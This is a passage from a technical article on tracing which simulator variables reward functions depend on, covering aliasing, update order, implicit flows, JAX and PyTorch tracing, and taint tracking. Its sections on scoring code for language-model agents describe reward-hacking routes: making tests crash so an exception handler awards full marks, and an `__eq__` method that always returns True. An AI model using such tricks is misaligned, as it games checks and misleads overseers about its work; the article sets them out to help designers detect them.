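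An analysis needs the index values to tell which parts of a shared array a reward reads. The feet-air-time term in LeggedGym-Ex reads `link_contact_forces[:, feet_contact_indices, 2]`. The code specifies the last index, which selects the vertical force, but the program looks up the feet indices when it starts. For a four-legged robot with 13 links and three force components per link, the term reads 4 of 39 values, but an analysis that doesn't know the feet indices has to report all 13 vertical forces. An engineer can get the indices by starting the environment once and printing them. Code that looks up bodies by name avoids the problem, because an expression such as `data.body('cube').xpos` includes the name as a constant string.

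### Rewards that write their own state

Besides its timer for each foot, the feet-air-time term keeps a record of whether the foot was touching the ground on the previous call. Simplified to one foot, the calculation is:

```python
down = contact or last_contact
last_contact = contact
landing = down and timer > 0
timer = timer + dt
reward = timer - 0.3 if landing else 0
if down:
    timer = 0
```

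The read set therefore includes values that the term itself wrote earlier. With steps of 0.02 s, a foot that spends 20 steps in the air earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 when it lands, before the framework applies the term's weight. This reward depends on the contact forces at every step of the flight, because any contact would have reset the timer. Two robots in the same physical state can receive different rewards if their feet left the ground at different times.

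The debugging routine that calls every reward term again can add an extra time step to the timer, and it can also erase the robot's landing reward. If it runs on the landing step, before the training code computes the reward, it prints the 0.1 and resets the timer. The training code then reads a timer of 0 and gives the robot nothing for the landing.

Terms can also interfere with one another. The framework runs its reward terms in a fixed order, and the air-time term overwrites `last_contacts`. Suppose a designer adds a term that pays 1 for each foot that is touching the ground now but was not on the previous step, according to `last_contacts`. The result depends on the configuration:

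| Configuration | What the new term pays for |
|---|---|
| New term runs before the air-time term | Each landing, as intended |
| New term runs after the air-time term | Nothing, because `last_contacts` already holds the current contacts |
| Air-time term has a weight of 0 | Every step on which a foot is on the ground, if `last_contacts` starts as false and nothing else updates it |

In the last case, the framework removes the air-time term, which contains the only code that updates the record, so changing the weight of one term changes what another term rewards. A list of reads would include `last_contacts` in all three cases. To tell them apart, the analysis must also list what each term writes and the order in which the terms run.

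### Reading a variable before or after it changes

The order of reads and writes caused a bug in AntMaze, a set of environments in which a simulated ant walks through a maze to a goal. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its Gymnasium-Robotics package explain that, in the setting where the episode continues after the ant reaches the goal, the code reset the goal's location before it computed the reward. The reward was therefore always zero, even when the ant reached the goal. Version 1.2.3, released in 2023, fixed the bug by computing the reward first.

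The read set contains the ant's position and the goal both before and after the fix, but the fix changes which value of the goal the reward receives. An analysis can detect this change if it records, for each read, the write that supplied the value. For the faulty version, it would show that the reward reads a goal that the same step has just replaced.

In the cube example, the same mistake would cancel the whole reward for a delivery. Suppose the simulator moves the goal 0.5 m away as soon as the cube arrives, and only then calls the reward function. The progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The goal has also become agent-writable, because the agent can make it move by delivering the cube.

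Derived values cause a subtler error because they can lag behind the state. MuJoCo stores the robot's configuration in `qpos` and uses it to compute the positions of the robot's bodies in space, `xpos`. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, `mj_step` first computes the derived values and accelerations from the current state, then advances the state. After the call, `qpos` is up to date, but `xpos` still describes the configuration before the last physics step. Gymnasium fixed an error of this kind in version 5 of Ant. Previously, the torso's coordinates in Ant's dictionary of extra information came from `xpos`.

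In Ant, each action covers five physics steps of 0.01 s. `xpos` lags one step behind `qpos`, so it is 1 cm behind when the robot moves at 1 m/s. A reward that takes both positions from `xpos` is nearly right, because it still measures 0.05 s of movement, shifted back by 0.01 s. A reward that takes the earlier position from `xpos` and the later one from `qpos` measures 0.06 s of movement but divides by 0.05 s, so the robot earns 1.2 instead of 1. Both versions read the torso's position twice, so an analysis can't distinguish them if its model of the engine records only that `advance` writes positions.

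The designer can call `mj_forward` after the last physics step to update `xpos`. This function performs most of the computation in a physics step, so with five physics steps per action it adds about a fifth to the simulation time. Ant's torso coordinates are already in `qpos`, so reading them there requires no extra computation.

### What copying and immutable state remove, and what they cost

Copying a value when saving it removes the alias. The Farama Foundation did this in Gymnasium-Robotics version 1.2.1 by making the functions that return positions and velocities return copies. As a side effect, any code that used to alter the simulation by writing to the returned array now alters only its own copy, without an error message.

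Copying only the values the reward needs takes little time and memory. For 4,096 robots with 12 joints each, the joint positions take up about 0.2 MB in single precision. Copying MuJoCo's whole `data` object takes much more time and memory, because the engine reserves enough memory in it for the worst case. According to MuJoCo's documentation, it is often significantly faster to save only the integration state, meaning the values that determine the simulation's future, and recompute the rest.

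The integration state also matters for the test that finds agent-writable variables by running the simulator twice with different actions. This state includes the previous step's accelerations, which the engine uses as a starting guess for its contact calculations. If the two runs start with different guesses, tiny numerical differences can grow quickly, and a variable may differ between the runs even though the actions did not affect it. Copying the whole integration state into both runs prevents this.

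Copying a value does not correct errors in when it is read or updated. A copy of a lagging position still lags, and a copy of the AntMaze goal taken after the reset is still the wrong goal.

JAX goes further by making arrays immutable, which means that no code can change them after their creation. An update such as `x.at[0].set(1.0)` returns a new array and leaves `x` alone. The MJX simulator returns a new state from every step:

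```python
before = d.qpos
d = mjx.step(m, d)
reward = (d.qpos[0] - before[0]) / 0.01
```

This reward is correct without a copy because `before` still refers to the old array. Two names can still share memory, but this is now harmless because the values cannot change. Every array update is therefore a strong update.

With immutable state, the air-time function would receive its timer as an argument and return the new timer along with the reward. A debugging call would then produce a second timer that the debugging routine discards, and the training code would continue with the right one. The designer would still have to get the order of events right. A program could still pass the new AntMaze goal to the reward function, but the mistake would be visible in the call's arguments. MJX also computes body positions before it advances the state, so they lag by one physics step, as in the original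 MuJoCo.

The main drawback is having to rewrite the code. Every function that reads or changes the state has to receive it and return it, so a framework like LeggedGym-Ex, whose reward terms keep their timers on the environment object, would need changes throughout. Updates also create new arrays, and although JAX's compiler can often reuse the old memory, it can't do so while the reward still needs the previous state. A movement reward therefore keeps two versions of the positions in memory.

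JAX prevents changes only to its arrays. A reward function can still change a Python object that holds them, for example by assigning a new timer to `self.timer`. If JAX compiles the function, this assignment runs only once, while JAX is tracing the function, and stores a placeholder instead of a number. The next calculation that uses `self.timer` then fails with an error.

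## How do branches carry a variable's value into the reward?

In the cube reward, `env.touches` affects `bonus` only by deciding which branch runs, but a bonus of 1 still implies that the count is at least 3. This dependence through the choice of branch is called an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow through assignment or arithmetic.

### Control dependence and the position label

In the program dependence graph of the cube reward, a control dependence edge connects the test `env.touches >= 3` to `bonus = 1`, but not to the `return` line, which the program reaches either way. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, find the affected statements by looking for the nearest point that every path from the condition to the program's exit must pass through. Everything between the condition and that point depends on the condition. Indentation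 is a poor guide to this, as an early return shows:

```python
if env.touches < 3:
    return progress
return progress + 1
```

The last line runs only when the count has reached 3, even though it is not indented. The two paths meet only at the function's exit, so the last line is control dependent on the test.

The standard remedy is to give the program's current position a label of its own. Inside a branch, the position carries the labels of every condition that led there, and the analysis adds them to everything the branch assigns. It drops them again where the paths meet. For an assignment to x at statement n, the propagation rule becomes

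$$L^{\text{out}}_n(x) = PC_n \cup \bigcup_{y \in \text{REF}(n)} L^{\text{in}}_n(y), \qquad PC_n = \bigcup_{c \in CD(n)} \; \bigcup_{y \in \text{REF}(c)} L^{\text{in}}_c(y)$$

where CD(n) is the set of conditions on which n is control dependent, including the outer conditions of nested branches. PC stands for program counter, the processor's record of which instruction comes next. The table applies the rule to the second half of the cube reward.

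| Line | Statement | Position label | Labels on `bonus` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `bonus = 0` | none | none |
| 5 | `if env.touches >= 3` | none | none |
| 6 | `bonus = 1` | touches | touches |
| 7 | `return progress + bonus` | none | touches |

At line 7 the analysis takes the union of the labels from the two paths, so `bonus` has the counter's label whichever way the test went. The result now has all four labels, matching the read set.

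Denning and Denning fix each variable's class in advance and have the compiler check the flows. The compiler combines the classes of the variables in the condition and requires that the combined class may flow into every variable the branch assigns. If the branch calls a function, the combined class must also be allowed to flow into everything that function writes. So if the cube reward called `env.pay_bonus()` inside the branch, every field that `pay_bonus` changes would receive the counter's label, even though the call passes no arguments.

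Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned this check into typing rules and proved that it works, which Denning and Denning had argued less formally. Their rule for a branch is

$$\frac{\gamma \vdash e : \tau \qquad \gamma \vdash c : \tau\ \text{cmd} \qquad \gamma \vdash c' : \tau\ \text{cmd}}{\gamma \vdash \text{if } e \text{ then } c \text{ else } c' : \tau\ \text{cmd}}$$

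The statement below the line holds if the three above it hold. γ lists the class of each variable, e is the condition, and c and c′ are the two branches. A command has type τ cmd if it assigns only to variables of class τ or higher. The `if` type-checks when a single class τ fits the condition and both branches.

Suppose there are two classes, trusted and untrusted. Trusted information may flow into untrusted variables but not the reverse, so "untrusted" is the higher class. The designer declares `env.touches` untrusted and `bonus` trusted. The condition is then untrusted, and no rule can lower its class. The branch may therefore assign only to untrusted variables, but it assigns to `bonus`, which is trusted, so no τ fits and the compiler rejects the function. If the designer declares `bonus` untrusted instead, the `if` passes, but `progress + bonus` becomes untrusted and the compiler rejects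 the `return` line. Only an endorsement or a change to the reward removes the error.

Volpano and colleagues proved that a program that passes these rules satisfies noninterference between untrusted and trusted variables, provided it terminates successfully.

### Flows through a branch that does not run

Here is another way to write the touch bonus, which pays exactly the same reward:

```python
bonus = 1
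if env.touches < 3:
    bonus = 0
return progress + bonus
```

Static analysis handles this version like the first, but a dynamic tracker does not. In the three-tap episode, the branch runs on steps 1 and 2, so the tracker labels `bonus` on those steps. From step 3 onwards the branch doesn't run, and `bonus` keeps the unlabelled 1 from the first line. The tracker therefore reports the counter on the two steps without a bonus and misses it on the 98 steps with one. With the original code, it misses the counter on steps 1 and 2.

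Denning and Denning introduce implicit flows with the same pattern, which sets y to 1 and then sets it to 0 if x is 0. When x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) calls a flow observable if the branch runs and hidden if it doesn't.

A tracker can guard against hidden flows by stopping the program. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call the problem partial leakage, in which a variable's label depends on which branch the program happened to take. The no-sensitive-upgrade check prevents this by stopping the program as soon as a branch with a labelled condition assigns to an unlabelled variable, which happens on step 1 in the rewritten bonus. Staicu and colleagues also describe a milder check that stops the program only when it uses the variable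 outside the branch, which here is one line later.

An engineer can avoid the stop by adding an upgrade statement, which labels `bonus` whichever way the test goes. A static pass over the function can list the variables that need one. Some false alarms will remain, because no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure runs.

### Masks, `where()` and traced branches

A simulator on a graphics card computes rewards for thousands of robots at once, and a Python `if` cannot go one way for one robot and another way for the next. Designers use masks instead, which are arrays holding true or false for each robot. The touch bonus has three common forms:

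```python
bonus = (env.touches >= 3) * 1.0
bonus = torch.where(env.touches >= 3, 1.0, 0.0)

bonus = torch.zeros(num_envs)
bonus[env.touches >= 3] = 1.0
```

The first two turn the branch into ordinary data flow. The comparison's result is an input to the multiplication or to `where`, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows still finds the counter.

The third form is a branch written as a subscript. It assigns only constants, and the counter decides which array elements receive them. Denning and Denning require a subscript's class to flow into the array, because after `a[i] := 1` on an array of zeros, anyone can find i by searching for the 1. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* includes a short loop that recovers a secret number this way. Reading from an array can also leak the index. For example, a designer could store the constants 0, 0, 0, 1 in a table and look up the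 bonus with the touch count as the index. An engineer should test how a tool treats subscripts before trusting it on array code. If the tool passes on the subscript's label and keeps one label set for the whole `bonus` array, the label also covers the robots with fewer than three touches, so the coarse labels catch the hidden flow as well.

`where` takes both values as inputs and uses a mask to choose between them, so the result carries the labels of both. Suppose a height penalty uses a ray sensor for robots on rough ground and a fixed target for the others. If the penalty is written with `where`, it appears to read the sensor for every robot. If the code that computes one side also updates a timer, it updates the timer even for robots whose reward uses the other side.

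JAX enforces the switch to data flow by raising an error when a Python `if` tests a traced value. JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* explains that a traced value is a placeholder for every array of a given shape, so `touches >= 3` could be true or false, but `if` needs one or the other. Python's `and` fails for the same reason. This is useful for a reward checker because a branch on a traced value cannot silently disappear from the graph.

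A designer can avoid the error by declaring the argument static. JAX then compiles a separate version of the function for each value it receives. The version for a count of 0 has no bonus, and the version for a count of 3 adds a constant 1. The reward is still correct, but neither graph has the counter as an input, so a checker that reads JAX graphs should add every static argument to the read set. `lax.cond` keeps the branch in the graph. JAX traces both sides, and the condition is an input to the operation. When JAX applies the function to a batch of conditions, it replaces `cond` with `select`, which chooses between two computed values as `where` does.

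PyTorch's older trace mode accepts functions that branch on a tensor's values. In *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (2025), thomasjpfan traces a function that adds 10 to the tensor [1, 2, 3] and subtracts 10 from [−1, −2, −3]. Tracing with the positive tensor records only the addition, so the traced function gives wrong results for negative inputs. PyTorch prints a warning that it will treat the condition as a constant.

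A trace of the cube reward made while the count is 0 omits the bonus. A trace made while the count is 3 gives 1 on every step, so a gripper that never moves gets 100. In both cases, only the warning shows that the reward depends on the counter. If the count is an ordinary Python number, PyTorch has no tensor to convert and gives no warning.

PyTorch has deprecated TorchScript, the system that includes trace mode, in favor of `torch.export` (PyTorch's *TorchScript*, 2018). The newer `torch.compile` handles branches more safely. It stops recording at an `if` that depends on a tensor, runs the branch in ordinary Python, and starts a new graph afterwards. PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025) recommends replacing the `if` with `torch.cond`, which keeps the condition in the graph. It also suggests computing the condition as a plain Python value before calling the compiled function. In the cube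 example, a designer would write `paid = (env.touches >= 3).item()` outside the reward and test `paid` inside. This avoids the graph break but also removes the counter from the compiled graph, so a programmer trying to clear the compiler's messages could accidentally hide the variable.

### The test that ends the episode

The training loop around a reward function also contains a branch. Simplified, it is:

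```python
total = 0
done = False
while not done:
    simulate_one_step(env)
    total += reward(env)
    done = terminated(env)
```

The line that adds to `total` is inside a loop controlled by `done`, so the position label gives `total` the labels of everything `terminated` reads. The end-of-episode flag therefore has to be a sink.

Suppose the designer replaces the touch bonus with a penalty of 0.02 per step for motor power, and ends the episode if the gripper hits the table. A delivery that uses all 100 steps earns 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, while hitting the table on step 5 without moving the cube earns −0.1. Hitting the table is therefore the better strategy, even though the reward function never reads the table contact.

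With positive rewards the incentive reverses. If the touch bonus is restored and a delivery ends the episode, a gripper that taps three times and delivers on step 40 collects 38 bonuses and 0.5 for progress, for a total of 38.5. If it never delivers, it earns 98. Delivering after the taps therefore lowers the score by 59.5, whereas with the same reward function it raised the score by 0.5 when the episode always lasted 100 steps.

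Applying the theorem of Volpano and colleagues to the reward function alone misses this channel, because that function finishes normally on every step. Covering the channel requires analysing the whole loop and treating the total reward as the output.

### Exceptions that become a pass

An exception is an error that makes a program abandon its current line and jump to a handler, if there is one, so every line that can fail is a hidden branch. Denning and Denning give the example of a program that adds a secret number to a running sum in a loop and writes the loop count to a public file each time. When the sum overflows and the program stops, the last count in the file reveals the secret's approximate size.

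Scoring code for a language-model agent can contain a more profitable version:

```python
def score(workdir):
    try:
        failures = run_tests(workdir)
    except Exception:
        failures = 0
    return 1 if failures == 0 else 0
```

The exception handler sets `failures` to the constant 0, perhaps so that one broken test run doesn't stop a long training job, but this gives full marks to an agent that makes the tests crash. A tracker without position labels then finds nothing from the agent's files in the score. To find the dependence, the analysis has to treat each operation in `run_tests` that can fail as a condition on which the handler depends. The handler's assignment then carries the labels of everything those operations read.

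Denning and Denning's remedy was for the compiler to ignore errors unless the program defines an action for them, and to check the flows into those actions. In a Python scorer, these actions are the `except` blocks.

Invalid numbers can produce a similar result without an exception. When a physics simulation becomes unstable, a position may turn into NaN ("not a number"), and every ordinary comparison with NaN is false. A success test written as "if the distance is greater than 2 cm, fail; otherwise pass" then passes. A test that passes only if the distance is at most 2 cm gives the same result for valid distances but fails on NaN.

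### Comparisons that run the agent's code

In Python, `result == expected` calls a method named `__eq__`, and the class of `result` can supply that method. If the agent's program returns an object, it can define this class:

```python
class Answer:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

The test `result == expected` is now true for any expected value. Swapping the two sides does not help. If `expected` is a list, the list's comparison method returns `NotImplemented` when given an `Answer`, and Python then tries the `Answer` method.

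A tool with a simple summary of `==` correctly gives the comparison the labels of both operands. A more detailed tool can lose the agent's label, because it follows the call into `__eq__`, which returns a constant. The position label fixes this if the analysis treats the call as a branch on the object's class. The position then carries the label of `result` while `__eq__` runs, and the constant it returns gets that label too.

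Static analysis also has to know which classes the object could have. Song and colleagues handle this in C++ by starting where the program creates each object and following the possible classes to each call. When the agent writes the class during the episode, its code isn't available to analyse beforehand. The scorer can avoid the problem by accepting only plain data. For example, the agent's program can write its answer to a file as text, and a separate process can compare the text.

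### How labels spread to every variable

The position label also marks values that carry no information about the branch condition. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, gives the example of a branch that sets a variable to 1 on both sides. The rule labels the variable even though it is always 1. Reward code could end up like this if a designer tries two weights and then sets both to the same number.

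Ordinary arithmetic also adds excess labels. She, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neutaint* that after `s = a + b` and `t = s - b`, the usual rules give t the label of b, although b has cancelled out. Each rule is correct for its own line, but errors accumulate across lines. Robot code has this problem whenever it converts the cube's position to gripper-relative coordinates and back.

Some of the excess comes from real dependences that engineers rarely care about. Ant version 5, for example, gives the healthy bonus only if all state values are finite, so the reward depends on every position and velocity. An analysis that reports the whole state is correct, but its list doesn't help an engineer find a suspicious variable.

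Resets can spread the labels further. If a failed health test triggers a reset, the reset code runs under a condition that carries every label, and it writes the whole state, so every variable then carries every label. The agent's label reaches the new goal position because, by falling over, the agent can decide when the simulator draws a new one. Analysing each episode separately prevents this.

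King and colleagues ran their tool JLift, a static analysis for Java that uses the position label, on three login methods from an SSH library and three cryptographic functions. They marked passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public, then checked by hand whether the program could follow the path behind each warning. Of the 887 warnings, 725 were false.

| Cause | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
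| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary branches | 46 | 14 (30%) |
| Java's automatic errors, such as using an empty reference | 757 | 706 (93%) |

The remaining 67 alarms came from other exceptions. Following branches helped a lot, because 145 of the 162 real leaks were implicit flows. But almost any line of Java can in principle raise an error, and the tool could rarely prove that a particular line would not. Programmers who use such a checker every day learn to silence it. A voting system of over 13,000 lines, written in a language with these checks, contained 568 empty error handlers, 429 of which used the variable name `imposs`, for "impossible".

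Staicu and colleagues studied the same trade-off in running programs. They collected 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems, wrote a policy of sources and sinks for each, and counted the flows that trackers of increasing strictness would detect. Forty-six were server-side packages with programming mistakes, such as passing a user's text to a function that executes it. The other ten ran in the browser and did things like identifying visitors by their installed fonts.

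Tracking explicit flows alone detected the problem in every server-side package, but some browser programs also required tracking the branches that ran. No problem required tracking hidden flows, which appeared in only five programs. Tracking branches was burdensome. Explicit tracking labelled 45.4% fewer assigned values than branch tracking and processed about 2.5 times fewer operations. Branch tracking also reported additional flows in five server-side packages, all of them false alarms. Stopping the program at every possible hidden flow was even more burdensome, because most of those stops did not correspond to any flow from a source to a sink.

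### Why light tracking is not enough for a reward

Staicu and colleagues conclude that explicit tracking suffices for most of the problems they studied. Neither study examined reward code, and there are good reasons to think that the conclusion does not transfer to it, even though the designer of that code has no wish to hide anything.

The most important difference is what counts as harm. In one of the JavaScript programs, a user's query reaches `eval`, which runs text as code. Branches on the query also set some other variables to constants. Staicu and colleagues say a warning would be a false alarm if one of those variables went to `eval`, because the attacker would control only whether the call happens, not what it executes. That is right for code injection, but in a reward function, controlling whether the program adds a constant is enough for an exploit. The gripper can't change the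 size of the bonus, but it still earns 98 points from it.

Reward code also contains many thresholds, success tests and health checks, whereas most of the security problems involved text copied from one place to another. Training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, whether a variable influences the reward through arithmetic or through a branch. The policy doesn't need to understand the counter, only to tap three times by chance often enough for training to reinforce the tapping.

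Scoring code for language-model agents is even less like the server-side packages, because it may run code that the agent wrote. Staicu and colleagues limit their conclusion to mostly non-malicious programs and expect attackers to use more sophisticated flows when strong controls are in place. Their browser programs, which may have been malicious, are the closer comparison, and tracking only explicit flows fell short on them.

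Measuring how much information flows could reduce the number of warnings. *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) replaces the yes-or-no label with an upper bound on the number of bits that pass from source to sink, including through branches, and applies the method to five real programs. This would rank Ant's test for finite values low, since the test almost always gives the same answer, but it would also rank the touch counter low. In a 100-step episode, the bonus either never starts or starts on one of steps 3 to 100, so there are 99 possible patterns, which is less than 7 bits. The cube's position can pass far more information to the reward, but it adds at most 0.5 to the total.

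King and colleagues suggest showing explicit flows first, then flows through ordinary branches, then those through exceptions. For a reward function, flows through ordinary branches deserve as much attention as explicit flows. In their Java programs, only 30% of the alarms from ordinary branches were false, a workable rate. The Ant health check can go on the list of endorsements, along with the reason: the agent gains nothing by making a value infinite.

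The checker can ignore most exceptions. An error in the reward function that stops the training run gives the agent no reward, so the checker needs to follow only the errors that some code catches. That code may be in the training framework instead of the reward function. Some frameworks might restart a crashed simulator and record a reward of 0 for the lost steps. If the task penalizes every step by 0.02, a policy would then get more reward by crashing the simulator than by finishing the episode.

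## What does tracking a reward while it runs add, and what does it miss?

Static analysis struggles with anything decided only at run time, such as which reward terms a configuration selects or which array a name refers to. Dynamic tracking attaches labels to the actual values, so it follows whichever method Python looks up and whichever memory the code reads. But each run shows only one path through the code.

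### A label beside every value

Schwartz and colleagues describe a tracker that pairs every value v with a label τ, written ⟨v, τ⟩. The tracker keeps one table of labels for variables and another for memory cells. A taint policy sets the rules for introducing labels, passing them on when an operation runs, and checking them.

In the cube example, each value read from a simulator variable gets that variable's label, and the result of each operation gets the labels of all its inputs. The check compares the labels on the returned number with those the designer allows, which here are cube, goal and last_d. The table traces one step where the count is 3, the cube is 0.30 m from the goal, and the previous distance was 0.32 m.

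| Line | Statement | Value | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `d = dist(env.cube, env.goal)` | 0.30 | cube, goal |
| 2 | `progress = env.last_d - d` | 0.02 | last_d, cube, goal |
| 3 | `env.last_d = d` | 0.30 | cube, goal |
| 4 | `bonus = 0` | 0 | none |
| 5 | `if env.touches >= 3` | True | touches, then dropped |
| 6 | `bonus = 1` | 1 | none |
| 7 | `return progress + bonus` | 1.02 | last_d, cube, goal |

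The check passes, although 1 of the 1.02 comes from the touch count. Static analysis misses the same dependence if it follows only data edges, but the problem is harder to fix in a dynamic tracker. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, a branch on user input may set y to 1, and the next line sets z to 42 whether or not the branch runs. A run that takes the branch contains both assignments, but nothing in it shows that only the first depended on the input. The tracker also needs the program text to distinguish them.

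Labels on memory cells solve the alias problem. If the reward reads the count through `env.grip_info`, which shares memory with `env.counters`, the tracker looks up the address and finds the counter's label. But if the reward uses the count as an index to look up the bonus in a table, the result has no label unless the policy also passes on the label of the address. Schwartz and colleagues warn that this stricter policy can cause constant false alarms. For example, the network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to choose a printing function from a table, so nearly every run would trigger a false alarm. Reward code often uses fixed indices, such as the positions of the feet in an array. These carry no label, so the stricter policy causes fewer false alarms there.

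### Logging every read

The simplest run-time tool is a proxy, an object that stands in for the simulator and records each attribute the reward function asks for:

```python
class ReadLog:
    def __init__(self, env):
        self.__dict__["_env"] = env
        self.__dict__["reads"] = set()

    def __getattr__(self, name):
        self.reads.add(name)
        return getattr(self._env, name)

    def __setattr__(self, name, value):
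        setattr(self._env, name, value)
```

After `log = ReadLog(env)` and `reward(log)`, the set `log.reads` contains `cube`, `goal`, `last_d` and `touches`. The `touches` count appears whatever its value, because the code reads it before choosing a branch. Adding a line to `__setattr__` would log the write to `env.last_d`.

If the reward function did not read x when it ran in a given state, it would have taken the same steps and returned the same reward with any other value of x, given the same random draws. So if two states differ only in x and earn different rewards, the read log from either one must contain x. The log misses a dependence only if the function never runs in such a state or if a read bypasses the log. For example, `if env.steps > 50 and env.touches >= 3` doesn't read `env.touches` until step 51, because Python skips the second half of an `and` when the first half is false,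 so a log of only the first 50 steps misses that dependence.

This proxy can miss reads. If the reward function calls a method of the simulator, Python runs that method on the original object, so the log contains the method's name but none of the variables it reads. This would hide almost everything in LeggedGym-Ex, where every reward term is a method. An engineer can fix this by temporarily changing the simulator object's class to a subclass whose `__getattribute__` method logs each read. The engineer also needs to wrap nested objects, since otherwise a read of `env.data.qpos` is logged only as `data`. The log records names, so a variable read through an alias appears under the alias's name, but the engineer can use NumPy's `shares_memory` at runtime to check whether two arrays overlap.

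The log also includes values that the code reads and never uses, such as the health test in the old *Ant*.

### Arrays that carry their labels

In NumPy and PyTorch, a subclass of the array type can intercept operations. It can store a set of labels, run the ordinary operation on the plain numbers, and give the result the union of the input labels. On the cube reward, this method reproduces the table above, with three labels on the result.

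At line 5, Python's `if` calls the `__bool__` method of the comparison's result, which has to return a plain True or False, so the label is lost. But the subclass can record the label before the method returns. Adding the recorded labels to those on the reward gives all four variables, whichever branch runs. It also adds a few variables that don't affect the reward, because it includes tests that only decide whether to print a message.

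Labels disappear when the code converts an array to an ordinary Python number, as with PyTorch's `.item()`. The engineer can make the subclass record these conversions or raise an error.

### Poisoning a variable with NaN

Almost any arithmetic on NaN gives NaN. *NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) uses this to find which inputs of a program affect which outputs. The method sets one input to NaN, runs the program, and checks which outputs become NaN. It doesn't need the source code. The table shows the cube reward with one variable set to NaN at a time, for the same positions as before.

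| Poisoned variable | Reward with a count of 0 (normally 0.02) | Reward with a count of 3 (normally 1.02) |
|---|---|---|
| `env.cube` | NaN | NaN |
| `env.goal` | NaN | NaN |
| `env.last_d` | NaN | NaN |
| `env.touches` | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A comparison with NaN is false, so setting the count to NaN switches the bonus off and leaves no NaN in the result. The reward stays the same if the count was 0 and falls by 1 if it was 3, a drop an engineer notices only by comparing the result with the normal reward. The test also requires a floating-point count, because integers have no NaN.

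Clipping can remove NaN as well. Python's `max(0, progress)` returns 0 when `progress` is NaN, but `max(progress, 0)` returns NaN, so the order of the arguments determines whether the cube's position appears to matter. NumPy's `maximum` returns NaN in either order.

Setting an input to NaN reveals some dependences that small changes miss. Ant's control cost has zero gradient when the robot applies no torque, but a NaN torque still makes the cost NaN. Sharpe tested the method on a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, and it found dozens of dependences that a standard method based on small changes missed. The method also gives false alarms. It reports that x − x depends on x. It also reports the inputs of any reward term whose weight is zero, if the code still computes that term, because zero times NaN is NaN.

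In the wing model, one input sets whether the wing has a supporting strut, and changing it changes the pattern of dependences. Sharpe's remedy is to repeat the test for every new value of such a setting and combine the results. This would work for a ray sensor that a user can switch on, but not for a threshold on a continuous quantity.

Poisoning variables one at a time takes one run per variable, but poisoning them in groups takes fewer. If only one variable out of 1,000 matters, poisoning half of the remaining candidates in each run finds it in about 10 runs. Sharpe also suggests giving each NaN its own tag, since a 64-bit NaN has room for about 51 bits of extra data. However, when an operation combines two tagged NaNs, the result normally keeps only one tag. In Python, `env.last_d - d` keeps the tag of `env.last_d` and loses the cube's tag.

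Line 3 also stores the NaN distance in `env.last_d`, which corrupts the next step's reward too, so the engineer has to restore the state after each test. MuJoCo resets the simulation if it finds NaN among the positions, so the method works better for tracing the reward function than for tracing the physics.

### Running the reward again with one variable changed

The most direct test applies the definition of dependence: change one variable, leave the rest alone, and compare the rewards.

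```python
def reward_with(env, name, value):
    trial = copy.deepcopy(env)
    setattr(trial, name, value)
    return reward(trial)
```

On the cube reward, changing the count from 0 to 1 shows nothing, and changing it from 2 to 3 reveals the bonus.

The copy matters because a second call on the same object returns no progress. Without the copy, raising the count from 0 to 1 between two calls would appear to lower the reward by 0.02. Copying a whole simulator may be slow or impossible, but the write log shows which variables need saving.

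Choosing which values to test is harder. A static pass can list the constants that the code compares against, so the engineer can test values on both sides of each threshold. On a simulator with thousands of robots, the engineer can also shuffle the counts among the robots and recompute the rewards. But if no robot has touched the cube three times yet, every shuffled count is below the threshold and the rewards stay the same.

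A related test works without the reward code. Xu and Chen (2021), in *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, wanted to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning at all, for example when the reward is how much customers spend after receiving marketing emails. They record what happens under random actions and train ten neural networks to predict the next state and reward. They then measure two things for each state variable:

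- **Reward contribution:** they replace the variable by its average over a small batch of data and measure how much worse the reward predictions become.
- **Action sensitivity:** they shuffle the actions among the examples and measure how much the predicted next value of the variable changes.

Networks respond a little to any change, so Xu and Chen subtract a baseline measured on models trained on shuffled actions. A variable counts only if at least three quarters of its measurements are above zero. In seven small test environments, the method found the built-in relationships.

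These scores measure how well variables predict the reward, which is weaker evidence than seeing the reward change when a variable is changed. In one test environment, a hidden factor drives both the state and the reward, so the state variables predict the reward even though changing them would not affect it. The method would also miss the touch bonus if random actions rarely produced three touches, or if the recorded state left out the touch count. An engineer who has the reward code should run it instead.

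### Compiled code

All four tools work on Python code, but much of a simulator is compiled. Alexopoulos, Karakatsanis and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cold-Start Latency in Serverless Applications via Dynamic Slicing*, measured what happens when a tracker ignores compiled code. Their tool, PyXtrim, shortens the start-up time of Python programs that a cloud provider launches on demand. It runs a program, works out which steps the program's visible results depend on, and deletes imports and function definitions that did not contribute to those results.

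PyXtrim's shadow interpreter repeats each step of the Python interpreter with labels in place of values. Each label identifies the step that produced the value, so each read can be traced to a particular write. Labels like these would have exposed AntMaze's early goal reset.

When compiled code uses a Python object, it normally calls a function in Python's C interface. PyXtrim replaces those functions with wrappers that record each access. With the wrappers switched off, 19 of the 31 test applications broke because the tool had missed dependencies and deleted code they needed. The wrappers would help less with a physics engine like MuJoCo, which works directly on its own memory. They wouldn't record its reads of individual positions or velocities, so the engineer still needs the hand-written model of what each compiled function reads and writes.

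The rules for such a model can come from a language model or from experiments. In *Mystra*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write taint rules for 56 JavaScript library functions. The rules passed tests for 19 of 32 behaviours at first, and for 29 after one round of feedback.

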